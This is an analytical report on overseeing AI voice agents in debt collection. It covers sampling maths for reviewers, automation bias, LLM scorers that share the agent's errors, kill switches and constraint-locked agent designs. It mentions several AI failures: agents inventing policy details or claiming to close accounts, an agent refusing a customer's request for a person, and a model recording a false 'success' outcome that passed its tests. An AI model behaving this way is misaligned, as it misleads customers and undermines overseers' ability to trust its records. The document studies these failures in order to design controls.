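The deploying firm's purchasing, security and compliance staff normally check the vendor. The Applying AI Podcast's *AI Governance and Consumer Protection in Modern Collections* gives an idea of what they ask in the United States, though EXL sponsored the series and an EXL employee, Mike Walsh, co-hosted the episode. Walsh would ask how the vendor trained its model, how it guards against bias, whether it is reselling another company's product, and how the client can trace the reasons for a particular settlement or payment plan. He would be wary of a vendor that wants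 30,000 hours of a client's call recordings, because those are private conversations with people who have no relationship with the vendor.

UK firms have reason to ask similar questions. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, found that a third of all respondents' AI uses came from third parties. The FCA has since warned against relying too much on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026). But a vendor's honest answers can still be wrong. Credit Nirvana could not have told a client about its exposed key before June because it did not know about the exposure.

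The next job is to approve what the agent may say and offer. Compliance staff can read a human collector's script line by line, but a language model composes its own sentences. Unless the vendor restricts the agent to approved sentences, compliance staff have to approve its instructions, the required disclosures, the range of offers and the events that should trigger a live handover. For example, EXL asks each client to confirm that a customer who texts "S" or "STP" means "stop". A client that said no would keep texting people who had tried to opt out.

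The next step is testing on simulated calls, which the vendor usually runs. Walsh recommends a thousand tests before launch, including calls from a car and calls with children or dogs in the background. At a conference, someone testing EXL's agent asked it to wait while he found his wallet. The agent told him to take his time. He said the same request had broken three other agents.

Even if none of the thousand test calls failed, an agent that holds 10,000 conversations a day could still mishandle about 30 a day. The result also depends on who plays the customer. A vendor's engineers will probably state a dispute more clearly than a tired parent who says "we've been through this". The deploying firm's complaints staff would make better testers because they know how customers talk.

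Most firms then start small. Sara Burton, a compliance consultant who appeared on the podcast, said her clients were using AI agents on well-defined groups of accounts, such as those with low balances. Walsh likewise advises against starting with customers who have broken a promise to pay. According to *A Bank Just Drew a Hard Line*, a blog post by the voice-agent vendor Oriserve, Commonwealth Bank tested an AI assistant for business customers on its own employees, then on selected customers, and planned to expand it gradually. The bank allowed the assistant only to summarise information and flag problems, not to make recommendations.

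UK firms can pilot AI while their regulator, the FCA, observes. PwC's *Scaling customer facing AI* lists complaints handling and debt resolution support among the uses that firms were testing with the FCA in December 2025.

A pilot on small balances mainly tests easy calls, because someone who owes £60 on a phone bill may just pay it. Someone who owes £6,000 is more likely to mention a divorce or a lost job. A firm that expands to large balances after good pilot results should therefore treat the expansion as a new pilot. A senior manager should decide whether to expand, using pass marks that the firm wrote down before the first pilot began. Otherwise the collections team, which benefits from expansion, will be judging its own results.

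### Nutun's harshness setting

Some of the most important choices look like routine tuning. Nutun's South African chief executive, Robert Amoils, told the audience at Zoey's launch that the company had changed the agent's "harshness" about five months earlier. Cline reports that, according to Amoils, the change worked well in parts of the portfolio, where it brought "a bigger pipeline, slightly lower conversion, but a better net outcome", and less well in others. He presented being able to vary the setting by campaign as a strength of the product, but did not say whether Zoey had become harsher or gentler.

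"Pipeline" here seems to mean the payments customers have promised, and "conversion" the share of those payments they make. Suppose 1,000 customers promised to pay before the change and half of them did, while 1,300 promised afterwards and 45% did. The number who paid would rise from 500 to 585, which is better for Nutun, but the number who broke a promise would also rise, from 500 to 715. Some of those people would have agreed to a payment they could not afford, and they would now have a broken promise on their record and get more calls.

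These figures are invented, but they show why choosing how harsh Zoey should be is a conduct decision as well as a commercial one. The measures Amoils mentioned can improve while more customers end up worse off. Changing Zoey's harshness setting also affects everyone in the campaign that afternoon, whereas a bad-tempered human collector affects only the people he calls.

Varying the setting by portfolio adds another risk. A portfolio of old payday loans probably contains more people in serious difficulty than a portfolio of missed phone bills. If a harsh tone brings in more promises to pay from the payday borrowers, that may be because they are easier to frighten, but a manager who looks only at collections would conclude that harshness suits that portfolio.

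Someone should therefore be accountable for how the setting affects customers. In a UK firm, this should be the senior manager responsible for collections. That manager could approve a range of tones and let the collections team make adjustments within it, provided compliance staff track broken payment plans, complaints and mentions of illness for each portfolio. The agent should also have to stay within that range during calls, because Zoey adjusts its tone in real time based on what it predicts the customer can afford. Nutun may already have someone accountable for this, but Amoils described the change only in terms of money collected.

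### While the agent is calling

Telling customers that the caller is an AI is the easiest control to build and check. Nutun's operations chief, Stephen de Blanche, told Mzekandaba that customers know Zoey is a bot, and Walsh says EXL's agent introduces itself as a virtual agent. If the vendor builds in this disclosure, a reviewer can confirm it by listening to the start of a few dozen calls. Some customers now have AI agents of their own. Burton warned on the Applying AI Podcast that a collector who discusses a debt with a customer's bot might be disclosing it to a third party without authority. She thinks each firm should decide in advance whether to deal with such bots.

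Contact limits belong in the dialling system, which the deploying firm's operations team usually manages. The system has to count calls by people and by the AI agent together. If each had its own dialler set to seven calls in seven days, a customer could receive fourteen. Someone also has to keep the limits up to date for each customer's location, which Walsh says has been a nightmare for companies that built their own agents.

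Live handover requires a trigger, a person free to take the call, and enough information for that person to help. Nutun passes complex arrangements to staff with a full summary so that customers don't have to repeat themselves. EXL's agent is supposed to transfer a customer who mentions bankruptcy if the client hasn't yet set it up to handle that subject. Walsh's other example is a customer who won't pay a utility company until it repairs the flower bed its workers drove over. When Klarna launched its AI assistant in 2024, it said customers could still choose to talk to a person. In 2025 it began recruiting more customer service staff after its chief executive conceded that cost-cutting had lowered quality.

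The main triggers call for different actions:

- **A dispute** should also stop collection. FCA rules require a lender or collector to suspend recovery if the customer disputes the debt on grounds that may be valid. If the transfer fails and the dialler rings again the next day, the firm has probably broken that rule.
- **Distress** needs more than a change of tone. EXL's agent adjusts its voice when a customer mentions a death in the family, which is better than sounding cheerful, but the customer may need a pause in payments that only staff can grant.
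- **Vulnerability** should lead to a note on the account, made with the customer's agreement where the law requires it, so that the next caller knows about it.
- **A request for a person** should need no reason. Eve initially refused Ben's.

Handovers also take more staff than a firm might expect. Zoey held about thirty conversations at a time during its demonstration. If each lasted three minutes, it would handle 600 an hour. If 5% of those led to a handover and each handover took ten minutes, five people would be on the phone continuously, and the firm would need several more to avoid queues. An operations manager who is short of staff can shorten the queue by making the handover triggers less sensitive, so compliance should approve any changes to them.

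Firms should score calls after they end. Zoey scores every call by Nutun's human agents on more than 100 measures, including whether they reached the right person. Neither Cline nor Mzekandaba reports who scores Zoey's own calls. Unscored AI calls may be common, because the podcast's host had heard of agencies that did not run AI calls through the compliance software they use for human calls. Burton would let one AI check another's greeting, closing and payment steps, but not yet the conversation in between, where most disputes and signs of distress come up. Her approach therefore still needs human reviewers, who may not catch every error.

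The complaints team sees errors that scoring misses, but only if complaints reach it. Under FCA rules a complaint can be spoken and need not include the word "complaint". A customer who tells an AI agent that the constant calls are making her ill has probably made one. If the agent records "refused to pay", the complaint is not counted, and a falling complaint rate may then mean only that the agent is bad at recognising complaints. Reviewers can test for this by searching recordings of calls logged as refusals for missed complaints.

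Good logs help settle what happened on a call. Walsh described a query about a text that a firm had apparently sent at the wrong time. The log showed that the customer had texted one second earlier. In the US, Regulation F requires collectors that record their calls to keep the recordings for three years. But to explain why an agent behaved as it did, a firm also needs to keep the model version, instructions and account data that the agent used.

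Burton also hasn't yet found a satisfactory record of who ordered changes to an agent. She once told a vendor about a problem and the vendor fixed it, but she wondered how anyone would prove to a regulator five years later that a compliance review had led to the fix. Such a record would also protect reviewers by showing that they had reported a fault and when.

Finally, someone must be able to stop the campaign. Firms that spoke to the DRCF complained that agents act much faster than anyone can review them, and suggested releasing new capabilities in steps, monitoring them live and using "kill switches". At the rate of Zoey's demonstration, an hour's delay would mean another 12,000 attempted calls. A reviewer who finds a serious fault after office hours should therefore be able to pause the agent without finding a director first. Restarting it can wait for a senior manager. The firm also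 needs to check for letters and direct debits the agent arranged on earlier calls, because stopping the agent doesn't cancel them.

### After an error

Companies talk about launches much more readily than about corrections, so there is little public evidence on this stage. The legal duties are clearer.

The deploying firm has to correct the account first. In a case like Ben's, this means changing the balance and the calling list, telling the creditor, and correcting anything the firm has sent to a credit reference agency. If the firm has sold the debt, the buyer needs the correction too. Otherwise the buyer may repeat the mistake a year later, unaware of the first complaint.

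The firm then has to find everyone else the error affected. Under FCA rules, firms that discover a recurring problem should consider customers who have suffered from it but have not complained. Searching transcripts for a phrase such as "already paid" can find some of these customers, but it misses those who used wording that staff did not think of. A firm could instead run the corrected agent over its old transcripts, list the calls that the agent now classifies differently, and have reviewers check them. People the agent reached on a wrong number are harder to help because the firm may not know who they are.

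UK firms must tell the FCA about significant rule breaches. They must also report a personal data breach to the data protection regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A senior manager normally decides whether an error is serious enough to report. American collection agencies have no general duty to report their own violations of the FDCPA, although their contract with a bank may require them to tell the bank.

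Burton said it is sometimes best for a firm not to have data on its agent's errors unless it has the resources to act on them. US regulators often ask what a company knew or should have known, so an agency that collects this data and does nothing has created evidence against itself. Her advice may be legally sensible for a small American agency, but it leaves customers with errors that nobody is looking for. A UK lender could not safely follow it, because the Consumer Duty requires firms to monitor how their customers fare.

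### What outsiders have checked

Surveys suggest that formal controls are common. In the Bank of England and FCA's 2024 survey, 84% of firms said they had a person accountable for their approach to AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). More than half reported nine or more elements of AI governance, such as policies and controls. But most named three or more accountable people or bodies, which can leave each assuming that another is watching the agent. The survey predates most AI agents that can negotiate a payment plan.

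OECD's *Putting agentic AI systems to work* reports similar findings from more recent interviews, held in 2026 with 25 organisations in 11 countries. None had given its agents unrestricted autonomy, and many required human approval at set points. The organisations described their own practices, and they included AI developers and public bodies as well as businesses.

CX Today's *Financial services AI rollouts risk leaving vulnerable customers behind, leaders warn* reports a survey in which about 77% of financial services leaders said their organisation's AI strategy could harm vulnerable customers, and 28% called the risk high. Yet 88% of organisations had increased their use of AI with customers over the past year. TechRound attributes the research to ArvatoConnect, which has an interest in the findings because it sells customer service to such organisations, but the leaders surveyed had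 little reason to exaggerate the harm their own strategies might do.

Outside checks are rarer, and their findings are worse. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to act on failings it detected in the use of AI at more than 200 financial services companies. Those failings concern AI in general, so they do not show how many firms supervise a collections agent badly, but they suggest that formally naming an accountable person does not guarantee good practice.

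The Lending Standards Board, which oversees voluntary codes for UK lenders, had 190 mystery shoppers try the webchats of ten financial providers. It found significant differences in customers' experiences, including between chats with AI and with people, according to Credit Connect's *Financial services providers’ webchats are inconsistent in meeting customer needs* (2025). About 19 shoppers per provider is too few to find rare errors, but the method would suit collections agents if lenders created dummy overdue accounts for outside testers.

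A company's account of its AI can change under scrutiny, as Commonwealth Bank's did. In July 2025 the bank announced 45 customer service job cuts, after saying that a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union replied that calls were rising and that team leaders were having to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that its assessment had been wrong. Nobody outside Nutun appears to have tested its claim that people and AI together collect 20% to 50% more effectively than either alone, or its claim that customers know Zoey is a bot.

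The table assigns each control to whoever is best placed to carry it out. The last column lists the parts that tend to have no clear owner in current practice.

| Control | Who should own it | What is left without a clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the vendor | Deploying firm | Suppliers behind the vendor |
| Approving instructions and offer limits | Senior manager, advised by compliance | Small changes after approval |
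| Testing on simulated calls | Vendor, to the deploying firm's pass mark | Retesting after a model update |
| Expanding a pilot | Senior manager | Nothing obvious in large firms |
| Tone or harshness | Senior manager | Effects on customers, if the firm tracks only money collected |
| Disclosing that the caller is an AI | Vendor | Dealing with customers' own bots |
| Contact limits | Deploying firm | A combined count across separate diallers |
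| Live handover | Deploying firm | Customers whose trigger the agent misses |
| Scoring the agent's calls | Reviewer | The whole task, in firms that score only human calls |
| Monitoring complaints | Deploying firm | Complaints the agent records as something else |
| Logs | Vendor | A record of who ordered each change, and why |
| Pausing the agent | Reviewer | Evenings and weekends, if only managers can pause it |
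| Correcting records | Deploying firm | Copies held by earlier or later owners of the debt |
| Contacting affected customers | Senior manager | People who never complained |
| Reporting to regulators | Senior manager | Most errors by US collection agencies |

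## Whether reviewers can find errors at this volume

Making reviewers responsible for scoring calls and pausing the agent does little good if they rarely see the calls that go wrong. They would then be responsible only on paper, and the firm would mainly have gained someone to blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. Whether reviewers can find the errors depends partly on how many of the calls they can review and partly on how well people spot mistakes in work that looks finished.

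### Listening to every call

Nutun expected Zoey to log about 230 hours of conversation in a day. Listening to all of it in real time would take about 33 people working seven hours each. A large collections company could hire them, but their wages would offset much of what it saved by using the agent.

Judging a call also takes longer than hearing it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), trained reviewers scored 242 retail and telecoms conversations with AI voice agents. Each reviewer spent about 24 to 36 minutes on a conversation and finished 10 to 15 in a working day. An ordinary compliance check would be quicker, because these reviewers also compared each call with a text version and an ideal version, and traced how the agent recovered from misheard words. If Zoey's conversations average three minutes, there are about 4,600 a day, and reviewing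 them all as thoroughly as in the study would take more than 300 people.

### What a random sample can find

Firms therefore have to sample. Suppose a fault affects a share p of calls, and reviewers check n calls chosen at random. The chance that none of them has the fault is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the fault affects one call in 1,000, a sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including a faulty call. As with test calls before launch, reaching 95% takes about 3,000 calls, or roughly two-thirds of Zoey's conversations for the day.

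Reviewers also have to notice the error when they hear it. If they notice only a share s of the errors they hear, ps replaces p in the formula. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found that this share depends heavily on the type of error. The study asked 2,784 people recruited online to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants caught 82% of figures with errors such as a wrong digit and 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to apply the reporting rules to recognise. In collections, a misread balance resembles the wrong digit, while a dispute that the agent treats as a refusal to pay is closer to the errors that participants usually missed.

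| Share of errors reviewers notice | Chance of finding a 1-in-100 fault in 300 calls | Chance of finding a 1-in-1,000 fault in 300 calls | Calls needed for a 95% chance of finding the 1-in-1,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 26% | 3,000 |
| 82% | 92% | 22% | 3,650 |
| 31% | 61% | 9% | 9,700 |

If a fault persists, reviewers get another chance to find it each day, so the number of customers it affects before they do also matters. A team that checks 300 of 4,600 daily calls hears about 6.5% of them. If it notices 31% of the errors it hears, it has about a 2% chance of catching each mishandled call, and the agent will mishandle about 50 calls on average by the time reviewers catch one. This average is the same for common and rare faults, but a fault in one call in 100 would produce 50 bad calls in about a day, while a fault in one call in 1,000 would take about eleven days. The firm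 can halve the average by doubling either the sample or the share of errors its reviewers notice.

The calculation assumes that reviewers have the same chance of noticing the error each time they encounter it. If none of them knows the rule the agent is breaking, they will miss every instance, however many calls they check.

### Faults that affect one group

Random samples are especially likely to miss a fault that affects only a small group. Suppose 2% of customers speak a dialect that the agent understands poorly, and it mishandles one in ten of their calls. That is one call in 500 overall. A random sample of 300 calls would include about six from these customers and have a 45% chance of containing a mishandled one. A reviewer who heard that one call would have little reason to connect the mistake with the dialect. If reviewers sampled only this group, 29 calls would give them a 95% chance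 of including a mishandled one, and a few dozen more would show them the pattern.

Speech recognition makes such faults likely. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) tested recognition systems on 129 hours of role-played service calls in 14 English accents. The gap between the best- and worst-recognised accents was large even for systems with good average scores. *TRIDENT* (2025) summarises older results, including average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers across five commercial systems.

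A firm usually doesn't know which customers speak which dialect, and recording it could raise data protection problems, since accent can reveal ethnicity. It can instead sample calls in which the agent kept asking the customer to repeat things, or in which the transcription software reported low confidence. It could also hire speakers of different dialects to make test calls. Reviewers should listen to these recordings instead of reading the transcripts, because a transcript includes any mistakes the software made. If the software transcribed "I've paid it" as "I'll pay it", the agent's request for a payment date would look reasonable in the transcript.

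### Accepting the machine's answer

Reviewers are particularly prone to automation bias, or trusting the machine too easily, when they start from the agent's summary of a call.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A firm therefore learns little by asking reviewers how confident they are.

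The people who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair itself, but the difference still suggests that a tight quota would make reviewers miss more defects.

A visible failure may make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is thin evidence because it covers only eleven tasks by six people. If the pattern holds, reviewers in debt collection may miss many bad calls, because they will nearly always reach one after a run of good ones.

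Experienced reviewers miss fewer errors than beginners, but they still miss many. In the coding experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

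Other studies are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. When experts did something close to their real job, researchers found much weaker bias or none. Experienced collections staff might therefore do better than the people in Beck's experiment. But they may also put in less effort as the agent improves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a recruitment experiment in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones with help from a high-quality AI.

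Paying reviewers for accuracy may not help much. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and it made no meaningful difference, although the bonus was only 75p. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Participants rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the correct one, which is a reason to let collections reviewers reject an AI agent's decision with one click and explain why afterwards.

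None of these experiments involved debt collection, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. A firm therefore can't assume that a detection rate from another study will apply to its own reviewers.

### Staying alert for rare errors

Research on attention also suggests that reviewers will miss errors. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They caught about 84% in the first half-hour and 74% in the second. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), later research shows that detection rates fall as the signal becomes rarer and the watch gets longer.

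People miss more targets when targets are rare, even in short tasks. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Errors in a well-tested agent's calls should be even rarer than one in a hundred.

These results apply most directly to someone watching live calls. Zoey held about thirty conversations at once during its demonstration, and a person monitoring them could properly follow only one. A reviewer of recordings can take breaks and replay doubtful passages, but they still have to decide to replay them. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people are most likely to skip their own checks when their mental workload is high.

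In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing an agent gradually makes people worse at overseeing it, because frequent approvals lead them to stop reading and they lose the skills they no longer practise. Their remedies include limiting shifts, rotating people between jobs, and planting known errors in the work to be checked. Rotation would suit collections well because reviewers could spend part of each week taking live handovers, which would keep them familiar with how customers dispute a debt. Planted errors would make mistakes less rare and let the firm measure how many its reviewers catch.

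### Having software score every call

Software can check all 4,600 conversations. It transcribes each recording and gives a language model the transcript, the firm's rules and a list of questions, such as whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity before mentioning the debt. The model answers each question, and the software sends the doubtful calls to a reviewer.

*Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026) tested 22 models on real calls from customers of Dialpad, a business phone company. The best models correctly answered 86% to 88% of yes-or-no questions about service quality and required steps. At that accuracy, checking for a rarely broken rule would produce many false alarms. If a scorer were right 88% of the time on both good and bad calls, and one call in 1,000 broke a particular rule, about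 five of Zoey's 4,600 conversations would break it. The scorer would flag four of those five, along with about 550 good calls.

Listening to those flagged calls would take about 28 hours and need four people instead of 33. But only about one flagged call in 140 would be a real breach, so the reviewers would again be looking for something rare. Each further question would add false alarms. A firm could flag only the calls the model rates most likely to be breaches. In the Dialpad tests, three of the models were right 91% to 96% of the time on yes-or-no questions when they gave their answer a probability of at least 90%. But flagging fewer calls would miss some real breaches.

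The models did much worse at choosing the outcome of a call from a list of 30, where the best got 55% right. Many also tended to pick a listed answer when "none of these" was correct. Nine of the models were decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and give each a probability. Eight of those nine recognised only 6% to 27% of customer requests that matched nothing on the list. A collections scorer with this weakness might file an unexpected remark, such as a customer's hint that someone is listening, under whichever familiar heading seems closest.

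Subtle breaches are harder to detect. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted rule violations in 318 simulated conversations about flights, healthcare and insurance. GPT-5 flagged 78% to 84% of the offending turns, depending on the industry. It correctly identified the relevant rule and any violation at every turn in only 28% to 47% of conversations. The researchers had chosen violations that another model missed, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5, so a firm might get better results today.

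The number of errors a model finds also depends on its instructions. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewing documents found only a small fraction of 145 planted errors. Adding one sentence that told them to verify the content roughly doubled the number they found, so a firm that hasn't tested its scorer's instructions may be missing errors the model could catch.

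### Errors that the agent and the scorer share

These detection rates may be too high if the scorer makes the same mistakes as the agent. If both run on the same model, the scorer may also misread "I sorted that out with the landlord" as a refusal to pay, and pass the call. A scorer that catches 84% of planted errors might therefore miss most of the agent's real ones.

Using a different company's model helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded others, it overrated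 models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models and ordinary language models also tend to make the same errors when they grade work.

The agent and the scorer may also follow the same faulty instructions. In *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026) trained a Thai debt collection agent to follow written procedures. An audit of their shared specification found 11 defects, and their metric apparently missed three of them. If a firm's instructions omit a required disclosure, the agent will leave it out and a scorer using the same instructions will mark the call as perfect. Someone who knows the law therefore has to check the instructions.

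### How far people agree

A firm normally tests its scorer against human judgements, but people also disagree with each other. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance: κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial".

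Correcting for chance agreement matters a great deal when most calls are fine. If two reviewers listen to nothing and each pass 90% of calls at random, failing the rest, they will still agree on about 82% of them. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people checking an AI application agreed on 83.3% of 60 test cases, but their kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance, was only 0.359.

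In *Everyone is unique* (July 2026), Yang, Tang and colleagues had five people with financial experience rate 200 simulated debt collection conversations. The raters scored how satisfied and supported the debtor would feel, and how well the collector communicated, on scales from 1 to 10. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.566. On a yes-or-no question where chance alone gives 50% agreement, that would mean agreeing about 78% of the time, though these raters had a harder task. The result shows that people disagree about good treatment, but they might agree more about whether the collector broke a rule.

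The same study reported that nearly 73% of a language model's scores fell within one standard deviation of the human scores. This makes the model a reasonable substitute for an average rater, but this agreement can't show that either is right about how a debtor would feel. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) describes human agreement as the practical ceiling for an automated scorer on such subjective questions.

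Reviewers agree more when the questions are more precise. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), people and models graded spoken AI responses against written criteria for each task, and kappa between them ranged from 0.77 to 0.87. A firm should therefore ask whether the customer said the debt was paid, and whether the agent then asked for money again, before it asks whether the agent was fair. A UK firm must still ask about fairness, because a compliant script alone doesn't satisfy the Consumer Duty. Even precise definitions don't always produce agreement. Singh and colleagues found that human scores for the telecoms calls were four to six times those of the models on whether the agent obtained confirmation before an irreversible action.

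### What firms should measure

On this evidence, a team that checks 300 calls a day should find a fault affecting one call in 100 within about three days, even if it notices only 31% of errors. It can also deal properly with cases that a customer or the software flags, if it has time. It will not catch every mishandled call, and it will probably find a rare fault only after dozens of customers have suffered from it.

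Each firm could replace these estimates with its own figures. The most useful figure is the share of errors that its reviewers notice, which it can measure by planting recordings with known errors among their ordinary work. It should measure this share separately for each type of error, such as wrong balances, missed disputes and missed signs of illness, because an average could hide a type that nobody catches. Reviewers should know that the firm does this, but not which recordings are planted.

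The firm should also have people check a random sample of calls that the automated scorer passed. If it checks only flagged calls, it will find false alarms but not missed errors. It should compare error rates across customer groups, using larger samples for small groups.

Two reviewers who check the same calls separately can help estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, including 10 of the first reviewer's 20. The second reviewer caught half of the errors the first one found, so 15 is probably about half of the total. That suggests about 30 errors, of which the two found 25 and both missed about five. The estimate will be too low if both tend to miss the same errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes the same problem with model judges, whose shared errors may not show up as disagreement.

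When choosing an agent, a firm could compare how many cases people must review for the whole process to reach a given reliability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of cases with one system and 29.6% with the other. At 4,600 conversations a day, that difference would be about 440 reviews.

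Nutun does not appear to have published any of these figures for Zoey. Without them, neither a regulator nor the firm's own managers can tell whether its reviewers are an effective safeguard. The figures would also make it easier to judge reviewers fairly. If a team catches only 30 of 100 planted disputes, it is probably missing most of the real ones too, and the senior manager would find it hard to justify disciplining one reviewer for a single missed dispute.

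## Whether the rules can be built into the agent

If reviewers find a rare fault only after it has affected dozens of customers, a firm would do better to prevent it. Some rules are easy to build in. For example, a dialler can count calls and block the eighth in a week. Rules about the conversation are harder, because somebody has to turn "don't discuss the debt with the wrong person" into a condition that software can check.

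Responsibility for a breach depends partly on how far the rules can be built into the agent. If the software cannot disclose a balance before an identity check, the people who wrote and approved that check should be responsible for most wrongful disclosures, and reviewers have less to catch. If the vendor only instructs a language model to check identity first, the model may fail to do so, and how the vendor chose and tested the model matters much more.

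### Three ways to build a calling agent

Suppose Ben tells the agent, "I sorted that out with the landlord."

Older automated callers follow a fixed script. Their designers list the replies they expect, such as "yes", "I can't pay" and "wrong number", and write the next line for each. Compliance staff can read every path before launch. But if the designers didn't expect a customer's reply, the system will ask the customer to repeat it or treat it as the nearest reply on the list. Each creditor also needs its own script, and someone has to edit it whenever the policy changes.

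A language model with written instructions would probably understand Ben. But because it composes its own sentences, it might also tell him that it has closed his account when it has no way to do so. *EVA-Bench* (2026) points out that a voice agent can complete a task correctly and still make up a detail of company policy.

In the third design, a language model interprets what Ben says but can reply only with sentences from a list the firm has approved. Ben might hear, "Thank you for telling me. A colleague will check this before we contact you again." Compliance staff can read the whole list in an afternoon. But sometimes no sentence on it will fit, as with the woman who can't talk because "he'll be back soon".

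### A call with the balance locked

Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues built an agent of the third kind for debt collection calls in Thailand. Each creditor's procedure is in one structured document, which they call a FlowSpec. A typical FlowSpec divides the call into 15 states, such as confirming who has answered, and lists 15 customer events that can move the call between states. It also defines seven tools (functions for tasks such as reading the account), 35 constraints, and a catalogue of 57 approved sentences.

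The agent begins by asking whether it is speaking to the customer. If the person asks what the call is about, the model can choose a reply from the catalogue, but the software blocks it from reading the account. Once the person confirms their name, the software unlocks the account tool. The agent must use that tool before it can disclose the balance, and can use it only once per call. The model then picks an approved sentence about the debt, and the software fills in the amount from its own records. Before the call ends, the model records one of the outcomes the document allows.

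The lock doesn't prevent every wrongful disclosure. The model could still reveal the debt too early by choosing a sentence that mentions it without giving the amount. The lock also opens when somebody confirms a name, which a father and son may share. A creditor that wants a date of birth too has to put that in the document. If it doesn't, the resulting disclosure is a fault in the creditor's procedure, not in the model.

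### What the FlowSpec tests found

The model's instructions, training conversations and tests all come from the same document. The researchers varied seven base procedures to create 297 artificial ones, and generated 2,506 training conversations from them. They trained a fairly small model, with 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), because their clients keep customer data on their own computers, where a larger model would not fit. They tested it on 43 simulated calls that used four procedures it had not trained on. It passed 15 calls before training and 40 afterwards. A model with 27 billion parameters passed 37 without this training.

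The small model passed only 15 calls even with the lock and the catalogue, so those restrictions were not enough by themselves. Many of its failures were omissions. It recorded the correct outcome in 22 of the 43 calls before training and in 40 afterwards. Ben gets another call if the agent fails to record a dispute, and a lock cannot prevent that omission, although it can stop the agent from reading an account too early.

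*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) also separates forbidden actions from omitted steps. It handles omissions by turning the policy into a map of the whole procedure. After each customer turn, a separate checker uses the map to direct the agent to the step it still has to take.

The FlowSpec results have several limits. The customers were simulated and the tests used text, so the model never had to handle poor audio. *τ-Voice* (2026) reports that a leading model completed 85% of customer service tasks in text, while the best voice agent completed 51% with clear audio and 38% with background noise and varied accents. FlowSpec also tested only one family of related procedures that was entirely absent from training, and the model passed 18 of the 21 calls in that family. The tests did not cover what happens when a creditor revises a procedure the model was trained on. All three researchers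 work for Amity, a vendor.

In a representative deployment, software could check only 8 of the 35 constraints. The other 27 were plain-language instructions to the model, and the tests did not measure whether the model followed them. A vendor that sells such an agent as "compliant by design" should therefore have to list which rules the software enforces and which appear only in the model's instructions.

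### When the written rules are wrong

The study's tests missed three of the 11 defects in the FlowSpec material. In one of these defects, three procedures led from a customer's silence to a successful outcome. The test for a silent customer was based on the same document, so the correct result in that test was also success, and the model passed by recording one. If "success" meant a promise to pay, the next collector would try to hold the customer to a promise they hadn't made.

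The other two defects that the tests missed were less serious. Three procedures used data fields for temporary notes, and the software that generated the conversations put its own working text into a customer-facing field in 441 of 970 recorded calls. The tests did catch a more serious defect, which disclosed the balance to an unverified person in about 1% of the generated conversations. Still, a firm can't rely on its tests to catch the worst errors.

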